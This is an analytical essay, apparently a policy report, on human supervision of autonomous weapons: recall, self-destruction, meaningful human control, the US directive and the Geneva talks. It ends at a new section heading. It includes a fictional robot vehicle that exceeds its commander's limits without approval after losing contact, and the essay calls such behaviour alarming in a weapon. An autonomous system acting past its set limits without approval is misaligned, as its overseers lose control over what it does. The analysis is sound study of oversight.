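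The commander in the example might have had two alternatives to a munition with no link. The first is a crewed aircraft with anti-radar missiles. Its crew could watch the target area, but they would have to fly within range of the air defences that the radar serves. The law probably does not require the commander to accept such a significant risk.

The second is a version of the same munition that headquarters can recall. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a radar will move beside civilians during the flight and the munition will then find it. Suppose also that headquarters always notices when the radar makes such a move.

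| Munition | Chance that the link works | Chance of an unlawful strike that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be recalled | None | 5% |
| Can be recalled, heavy jamming | 10% | 4.5% |
| Can be recalled, little jamming | 90% | 0.5% |

Where there is little jamming, recall cuts the risk by nine-tenths. A commander who had both versions available and chose the one without a link would probably breach the duty of precaution unless there was a good reason for the choice. Under heavy jamming, recall reduces the risk very little, so the choice is much easier to defend, but a tight time limit would still be feasible.

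The standard for a good reason is rather flexible. States define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a surveillance drone that could help to identify a target but that commanders need elsewhere, perhaps for an operation in which it would spare more civilians. Similarly, a commander could save the last few recallable munitions for an attack on a city. Their expense would be a weaker reason to save them. An autonomous weapon may sometimes be the more careful choice, if it has better sensors than any crewed system available.

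These tests have a large gap because they compare only the weapons available to a commander. A state that buys only fire-and-forget munitions will never find recall feasible. According to Bruun and colleagues, some of the experts in Stockholm argued that the duty to cancel obliges states to develop weapons that preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others saw fail-safes only as features for a commander to consider, so a weapon without them could still be lawful in limited circumstances.

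Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher think this does not fill the gap, because precautions depend on the particular attack and lawyers therefore cannot assess them when they review the weapon. If they are right, existing law regulates the commander's choice much more tightly than the purchasing decisions that determine it. This is probably the best legal argument for the ICRC's proposed rule on design.

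In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, offers the more general standard that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear in an operation. They need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon when circumstances change. But McFarland also observes that the law tolerates missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines left in place for long periods without direct supervision.

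This standard is partly circular, since the dispute is about what those obligations are. It becomes more useful when McFarland treats intervention as risk management. The person in charge watches for developments that would make the risk of a violation unacceptable, and needs to be able to respond to them. One such development is a "runaway failure", much like Scharre's faulty drones that nobody can stop. By this standard, a single munition over an empty desert may need no communications link, while a fleet of reusable drones over a town would need a very reliable one.

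### Does a person have to do the cancelling?

Software could also call off an attack. The munition in the example might carry a map of hospitals and be programmed not to attack any radar within 500 metres of one. It would then not attack the radar at minute 70, with or without a link.

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that future weapons may do it as well as people or better. Germany has likewise argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. Schmitt and Thurnher, more modestly, expect people to keep making the judgements for the foreseeable future, but to make some of them earlier. For instance, somebody could decide before launch how much civilian harm the destruction of a tank would justify,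 and program that figure into the weapon as a limit. The software would only check whether a strike would exceed it.

The ICRC replies that the duties belong to people, that a sensor or self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy them, and that an algorithm cannot decide whether an attack is lawful. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac trace this dispute to an older question about whether the law of war regulates only the effects of military action or also requires human beings to make certain evaluations, however good machines become. If it regulates only effects, armies can use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results.

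The two views differ less in practice than in theory, at least for the radar, because on either view a person would have chosen the 500-metre distance and the map before launch. The difference matters when the map is wrong, for example because doctors moved their patients into a school the night before. A headquarters with a working link can respond to a telephone call from the school, but the munition can hold back only for reasons that somebody thought of in advance. That is a strong reason to keep the link even if Jensen is right about the law. An army with a reliable map should use it too, since a supervisor may miss the call.

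### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

A radar remains a military objective for roughly as long as it exists, but a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded can become *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and protected from attack within a few seconds.

Even people can find it difficult to recognise that a soldier is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, some states, such as France and Belgium, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, such as the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines for medical help.

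The measures that protect the hospital hardly help a soldier who surrenders. A map cannot show who is about to surrender, and a time limit of 40 minutes, or even one minute, is too long if a soldier raises both hands three seconds before the strike. A radar crew can switch off its transmitter, which leaves a munition that searches for radar signals with nothing to match, provided that it has not already begun its dive. An infantryman has no similar way to avoid a munition that identifies people by their appearance.

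Schmitt and Thurnher point out that armed forces already attack targets beyond visual range, and that nobody seriously calls the weapons they use inherently unlawful. An artillery shell cannot recognise that someone is surrendering either. These are fair objections to any rule that every weapon must be recallable until impact. But gunners fire where they have reason to believe the enemy is fighting, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A weapon that searches for people for an hour is likely to find some of them after the fighting has moved on, and the person who activated it knew nothing about their condition.

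The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It adds that sending out large numbers of these weapons could, depending on the circumstances, also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If the weapons cannot recognise surrender or wounds, they may keep striking people who are already out of the fight.

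A supervisor who understood the situation and had enough time could prevent some of these strikes. This is probably where existing law comes closest to requiring that someone be able to stop each individual strike. The ICRC recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, rather than rely on supervisors to prevent such strikes.

### What do the mine treaties suggest?

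The oldest precedent is the 1907 convention on naval contact mines, Hague Convention VIII. It required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also restricted where and for what purpose navies could lay mines, and required precautions for peaceful shipping.

An hour is a long time for an aerial weapon. If the same rule applied to the loitering munition and its link failed at minute 30, the munition could keep searching for targets until minute 90 and would still strike the radar beside the hospital.

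Rules for landmines followed in 1980, and Amended Protocol II tightened them in 1996. Under its technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup feature must disable those that fail, so that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines still works after 120 days. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons also combine self-destruction with a backup.

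The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions makes a similar trade-off. It bans most weapons that scatter smaller explosives, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and attacks a single target object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption does not require that anyone be able to call off the attack after launch.

These treaties are evidence against the idea that Article 57 already forbids every weapon that nobody can stop after activation. If it did, states would have had little reason to agree, 19 years later, on how long unattended mines may stay active. States have generally accepted a loss of control provided that something else limits the harm. That supports the ICRC's fallback option, self-destruction, more than it supports a duty to keep a person connected to every weapon.

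The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which are set off by their victims, is the exception because it allows no such condition. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and it binds only the states that joined, which do not include the United States. It is also an imperfect precedent for a munition that flies for two hours, because much of the harm from landmines comes from their staying in the ground long after the fighting ends. A working time limit would prevent that harm, but an anti-personnel mine's fuse would still respond in the same way to a soldier on patrol and to a wounded soldier crawling home.

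## Does meaningful human control require a supervisor?

Existing law does not settle whether somebody must be able to stop an autonomous weapon after activation. Many people who want a clearer rule call for "meaningful human control", the idea that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. Few governments or experts object to that idea, but they disagree about whether careful planning before activation gives people enough influence or whether somebody must still watch the weapon afterwards.

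### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. The British government had told parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control", but its military doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that would look for a type of target and fire based on its own sensor data. The doctrine called this a small technical step, and entirely legal if the aircraft could apply the law properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control.

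The group asked instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and set three conditions for it. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

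None of these conditions includes a way to stop the weapon. Article 36 also accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. On that wording, a short flight against a single radar might be acceptable with nobody watching, but a reusable drone that moves from target to target all day would not be.

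The phrase "meaningful human control" became a major theme when states held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute its success partly to its simplicity, since diplomats need no technical knowledge to understand it. It also lets delegates skip the argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Its "constructive ambiguity" helps too, because governments that want different rules can support the same words.

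That ambiguity grew as the phrase spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were already leaving out "over individual attacks". Without those words, a government can mean control over a weapon system as a whole, which good testing and clear orders might provide. It can also mean control over each attack, which comes much closer to requiring a supervisor. The United States prefers a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners for a ban use the original phrase to define what they want banned. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

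Even supporters of meaningful human control have complained that it is vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, Cook recommends the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone defines what it means in practice. In 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still described the concept as relatively vague and contested among lawyers.

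There is wide agreement that a person's mere presence is not enough for meaningful human control. Article 36 (2015) did not want to count someone pressing a button when a computer prompts them. The point now also comes up outside the military debate. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) calls for people to be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. A supervisor is therefore not sufficient for meaningful control, and whether one is necessary depends on which account of the concept one accepts.

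### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of the concept. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for their actions when they act from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger but still be unable to do it. Their decision-making process does not respond to the reason, so they are not fully in control. The paper treats a weapon, together with the people who design and use it, as one such process, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

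**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. If children were at the target, it would detect them and not fire, and if there were no children, it would not report any. A good record is therefore not enough. Researchers once trained a program to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but they found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a weapon that has struck only lawful targets so far still fails the test if it would also have fired with civilians there.

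**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where drivers who could not control the car are still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. If the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

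Neither condition mentions a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not have to be close to the event in time or space. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and simplifying the surroundings can make tracking easier. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may be under control on a road closed to cyclists. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a robot that could start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, such as most present-day battlefields, would not be under meaningful human control. They base that conclusion on what machines could do in 2018 and leave open the possibility that later weapons might meet both conditions.

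This account explains well why a supervisor may be needed, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them, and the only standard the account gives is a "reasonable threshold". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the two conditions to AI agents, also points out that a system can track near-term reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. For example, a munition that reliably finds transmitting radars does what its operator told it to do, but perhaps not what the commander wanted, which was to weaken the enemy's air defences without killing patients.

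Control in this sense also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot operate within the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, meets both conditions. The attack is deliberate and unlawful, and the commander is clearly to blame for it.

### Strict control by default

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, look for a requirement for human control that states could write into a treaty. They think human control should prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make sure that somebody can answer for an unlawful strike, and keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. They reject any single formula for doing all this, arguing that none could allow a missile shield and still ban much more dangerous weapons.

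They propose a strict default with exceptions, and states would have to agree on each exception internationally. The exceptions depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Using Sharkey's five levels, their rules are roughly as follows:

- **By default**, a person chooses the target, with or without suggestions from a program (levels 1 and 2).
- **Approval is enough** (level 3) when planners have already chosen a known target that they can map with reasonable certainty. The person then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Approval can also be enough in a structured setting where a person confirms that there are no civilians.
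- **Override is enough** (level 4) for defensive systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS.
- **Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making** make a weapon less predictable, and always count strongly in favour of levels 1 and 2.
- **No human involvement after activation** (level 5) is incompatible with meaningful human control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give two slightly different versions of the rule on override. Their longer report allows it for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, while the shorter *Filling the Empty Box* allows it for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. An uncrewed boat with a gun that shoots down missiles would qualify under the second wording but not the first. The first seems better, because a state has less reason to accept the risk of a wrong shot when the weapon protects only a boat.

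They have two reasons for not accepting override more widely. As offensive weapons get faster, a decision can be over before a supervisor is able to intervene. They also argue that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to overrule choices the machine has already made. The experience of the Patriot crews in automatic mode supports the second reason.

A weapon that attacks people needs at least level 3 even where there are no civilians, because somebody has to check whether a soldier is surrendering or wounded. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry on the edge of the demilitarised zone. States might also have to tell each other which weapons they operate below the default level and why. That would expose the exceptions to criticism, although armies would probably be reluctant to publish such a list.

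### Informed decisions before launch

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worked in the opposite direction, from weapons that armies already use without much controversy. In a pilot's attack on an aircraft beyond visual range, sensors and computers supply all the information, and a computer then steers the missile. Yet the pilot seems clearly to be in control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, conclude that control has three components:

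1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The first component excludes a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. It allows a fire-and-forget missile, because trained operators know how the missile behaves and can choose when to launch it.

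Horowitz and Scharre were arguing partly against a stricter 2014 standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired. The standard required "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. They replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could call back a stone once it was thrown. A definition that almost no weapon in history has met is of little use for identifying what is new about autonomy.

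That is a good argument against requiring an abort button on every weapon, but it is weaker for loitering munitions. A stone or an artillery shell lands before the decision to launch it has had much time to become out of date, while a loitering munition can stay in the air long enough for the situation to change.

Their third component could also require more supervision than it seems to. They acknowledge that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, and a year later Scharre argued that people are valuable chiefly because they can halt such a failure. A reusable drone with several missiles may therefore need somebody who can switch it off to count as controllable in their sense, while a munition with one warhead may not.

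### How the accounts judge the radar-hunting munition

In the earlier example, a munition searches for radars around a town for two hours, and after fifty minutes the enemy moves a radar beside the hospital. The table applies the three accounts to that flight and to two variations of it.

| Flight | Tracking and tracing | Strict default with exceptions | Informed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours around the town, no link | Not under control | Not under control | Doubtful, unless limits keep it away from the hospital |
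| The same flight, with a supervisor who can abort | Under control, if the supervisor can see the surroundings in time | Not under control, since a person must choose the target | Under control, if the commander knew enough at launch |
| Ten minutes over empty desert, no link | Probably under control | Not under control | Under control |

Without a link, the munition fails the tracking test because it would dive on the radar whether or not the hospital was there. With the hospital map and 500-metre limit from the earlier example, it would respond to the hospital, but not to patients whom doctors had moved into a school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to ask whether this is responsive enough. For Horowitz and Scharre, a commander with good reason to trust the map probably made an informed decision, and the strike on the radar beside the school would be an accident with a weapon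 under control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini are not satisfied with a supervisor who can only abort. They discuss a newer version of the Harpy munition and worry that an enemy could quickly move a radar next to a school or hospital. Because the munition is offensive, loiters, and attacks targets that nobody had identified beforehand, the default is more likely to apply, and a person would then have to select the radar as the target.

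Their position is hardest to accept in the case of the desert flight. If nobody is within 50 kilometres except the radar's crew, it is hard to see what a supervisor would do during those ten minutes. But a flat prohibition has a practical advantage, because an army allowed to dispense with supervision in "empty" places would be tempted to describe many places as empty, and outsiders could rarely check. A fair compromise would be to negotiate an exception for short flights against narrow target profiles in remote areas. That would fit their general method, but it would contradict their statement that level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control.

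### Control through planning, or "meaningful human command"

Critics of live supervision say that control should come before activation. The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a similar argument by the legal scholar Mark Roorda. He argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly responsible if they choose to use it elsewhere. Armies already control artillery and cruise missiles through intelligence, choice of weapon and orders, without expecting gunners to supervise shells after firing them.

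Recent versions of this objection replace control with command. Devitt (2023) suggested that commanders write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous system, setting out what it may do in a range of situations. They are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes about treatment in case they later cannot express them.

Hepworth and colleagues (2026) use "meaningful human command" more broadly, to mean their extension of mission command to machines. They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator oversees the system directly and can intervene. They argue that such control needs continuous links that an enemy can attack, and gives up the speed that autonomous systems are built for. They also think it fits badly with how armies assign responsibility through the chain of command.

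Part of this disagreement is with a definition of control that requires a permanent link. Horowitz and Scharre do not require one. They count a well-informed launch of a fire-and-forget missile as control, and such a launch is close to what Hepworth and colleagues call command.

The most interesting part of the new proposal is its worked example, in which a fictional robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a route and orders the vehicle to report any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

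It is sensible for an ambulance to exceed its limits when it cannot reach its commander, because the soldier could die waiting. The same behaviour would be alarming in a munition. It would be close to what Scharre calls fail-deadly, and the commander's approval would come after the explosion. The ambulance is also supervised far more than the word "command" suggests, since it sends regular updates and requests a decision when it reaches a limit. Nobody could supervise a munition this way without a communications link.

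Hepworth and colleagues also use this story and a review of recent research to revise a 2020 assessment of whether machines can follow the principles of mission command. They change the earlier author's answer on understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative from "Yes and No" to "Yes", with some qualifications. Because the vehicle in the story is invented, its good behaviour is very little evidence for that change, and no evidence that the change applies to weapons.

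### When the facts change after launch

The main objection to all these proposals is that a judgement made at activation cannot take account of facts that arise later. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the Dutch approach, within limits, for targets planners already know about and can map. They reject it for targets the weapon finds along the way, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold. The state still owes civilians the same care, but by then none of its people can act on that duty.

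The longer a weapon flies, the more likely it is that something has happened to make the strike wrong. Suppose that such events occur at random around the town, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that none has occurred since launch is about 99 per cent after ten minutes, 90 per cent after two hours and 64 per cent after nine hours. In a remote desert where they occur once every 2,000 hours, the chance is still above 99 per cent after nine hours. These rates are invented, but real planners have to make some estimate like this, whether or not they write it down.

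Defenders of planning can answer that good orders anticipate change, and the limits set before launch may be enough for a ten-minute flight. But those limits cover only the changes that someone foresaw. The medical comparison also fails here, because a doctor who reads an advance directive can see the patient and judge whether the patient had this situation in mind, whereas no one makes that judgment when a munition over the town follows its preset limits.

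Planning is also harder than the objection implies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. This includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately if necessary. They doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because a procedure requires it. If a commander cannot say how the weapon will behave near a hospital, signing the launch order does not amount to exercising control.

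This reply justifies supervision only if the supervisor can learn the new facts. If an army cannot give the supervisor a picture of the town or a line to headquarters, shortening the weapon's flight would protect the patients better than an abort button would.

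## What have states agreed about supervision, and where do they disagree?

Governments broadly accept that people should limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration before they activate it. They disagree about whether anyone must still be able to intervene afterwards. The written policies of the United States and China differ on this question, and both are less clear about it than they first appear.

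### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to supervise the weapon, and people may exercise all of this judgement before launch. For example, a commander who knows how a fire-and-forget munition behaves, and chooses it for a particular area and time, could meet the requirement without a communications link to the munition.

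Some other requirements do concern what happens after activation. The limit on the time and area of an engagement works as an automatic stop, which the software can apply without human supervision. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A strict reading would require a way to stop every weapon that uses AI, but the department evidently does not read the principle that way, since the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes unsupervised ones.

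Supervision makes a bigger difference to how a weapon gets approved. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Some supervised defensive weapons skip this review and go through ordinary approval. The table applies these rules to weapons like those discussed earlier.

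| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| The same gun on an uncrewed boat, protecting the boat | No | The directive also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Drone with terminal guidance and no autonomous mode | No | An operator selects the target |
| Supervised loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes | It attacks rather than defends |
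| The same munition without a link | Yes | It attacks, and nobody supervises it |
| Supervised sentry gun that fires at people | Yes | The exemptions for lethal weapons cover only objects as targets |

The exemptions are broadly sensible, since they cover the uses where supervision is most practical and the targets are least likely to be civilians. The exemption for the uncrewed boat is harder to justify, since it has no crew to protect. Another weakness is that a weapon counts as supervised if it is designed to let operators intervene in time. Realistic testing and operator training are compulsory for all these weapons, but the definition sets no minimum for how many of the weapon's mistakes a crew must catch. An army could therefore use the lighter process for a system whose crew does little better than the Patriot crews did in 2003.

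The review itself is also not absolute. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it.

The 2023 text has no specific rule for a lost link. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in a long list of possible causes of failure, which also includes software errors and decoys. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such failures to acceptable levels, but the department adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

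The 2023 text is looser than the 2012 rule, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 text does not bar weapons that do this, but it classes them as having an autonomous mode, so they normally need senior approval.

### The directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also required a review every year after that, giving the directive its first fixed revision cycle. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

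The memorandum's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

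Testing deserves at least as much attention as the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." A new version of the US directive on autonomous weapons could keep that phrase word for word and still weaken supervision a great deal by giving testers less time to find out whether operators can use the stop button.

Public statements about the directive do not always match its contents. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each target, but the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no such approval and sets out how officials may authorise them. The statement is accurate only if "in the loop" includes a person who launches the weapon and then has no further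 part in the attack.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is about whether a supplier can set its own limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The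 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so they do not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

### China and the weapon that nobody can stop

China gives the ability to stop a weapon a more prominent place, at least on paper. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

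- They are lethal.
- They carry out the whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They learn by themselves and extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war.

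China appears to call a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so the third, "impossibility of termination", would not by itself rule out unsupervised weapons. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five. A fire-and-forget munition that homes in on radars has the first three, but it does not kill indiscriminately or learn new skills by itself, so it is not clearly unacceptable. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's two categories therefore leave out the weapons that armies are most likely to buy.

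In Geneva on 1 September 2026, China wanted human control to be a core element of the text but sought less strict provisions, according to the automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It asked to soften the measure on deactivation so that developers would build in suitable deactivation and self-destruction features as needed, and pointed out that some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose contact. It also objected to naming scale, duration and geographical scope as limits, and preferred to keep only the types of targets.

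Having a weapon switch itself off when it loses contact is a reasonable way to stop it when its supervisor no longer can. But if the weapon stays in contact and its supervisor is inattentive, it could keep attacking until it runs out of fuel, unless it also has a limit on duration or area.

### The Geneva talks and the December 2025 draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocols include the 1996 rules on landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block agreement. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning the result could be a binding treaty or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept a running draft of the elements.

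The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
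- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

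The "and/or" matters most for supervision because a state could satisfy that measure with a timer and no communications link. Under the draft, a self-destruct mechanism can therefore take the place of a person with a stop button, much as the older rules on mines allowed self-destruction in place of control.

A commander using the earlier munition that hunts radars around a town could give it a perimeter, a two-hour timer, a single warhead and a target profile that covers only military radars. Those limits would meet much of the list, but the munition could still hit the radar beside the hospital. Compliance would depend on whether the commander could adequately anticipate the effects of the flight. The draft names the kinds of limits but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether two hours over a town is allowed.

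The draft also asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This is welcome but vague. Engineers and psychologists could have given more detailed advice, such as testing crews with false targets.

The group described all this as provisional, since nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the measures, which it valued as practical guidance on human judgement and control. By then a new draft was circulating, in which the measures had become subparagraphs of paragraph 36.

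### The argument over one sentence

When the experts met again on 31 August, in den Bosch suggested changing "human judgement and control" in the requirement to "control and human judgement". The new wording would also let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects of the attack that using the weapon will comply with the law.

Ireland proposed alternative text on the morning of 1 September. Control would not need to be constant or direct, but people would have to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Most speakers that afternoon responded to the proposal.

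Norway said the proviso about expected effects was not enough because it could suggest that a decision made before activation always suffices. It accepted that such a decision sometimes does, but said the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Norway therefore wanted to add that people must be able to act on their judgement when a new assessment is required.

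Pakistan made a similar point about the grammar. A state could decide in good faith, before launch, that its weapon would comply with the law, and that decision would count as the control regardless of what the state could do about the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. A commander can be very careful and still lack the capacity to act if the munition does not respond.

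Singapore objected that a capacity lasting throughout the operation seemed to imply constant human control and so to contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person would probably have no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

Singapore and Finland are right about Ireland's wording if it is read literally, because an artillery shell would fail the test, and so would a missile interceptor in its last second of flight. But Norway had a good answer, which was to read the sentence as meaning that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. On this reading, an interceptor that flies for five seconds is not a problem, because new information is unlikely to emerge in that time, but the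 munition over the town is, because the hospital's situation changes more than an hour before the flight ends.

Israel's objection is more fundamental, and changing the wording about time would not resolve it. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. It also denied that the law requires a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the use of the weapon complies with the law rather than on how people make the decision. This is the older dispute about whether the law of war regulates only effects. If Israel is right, keeping the ability to intervene may be useful, but the law does not itself require it.

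Sri Lanka, by contrast, called indirect control a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. But it accepted that control in real operations has practical limits, and it was open to a compromise.

### Direct and indirect control

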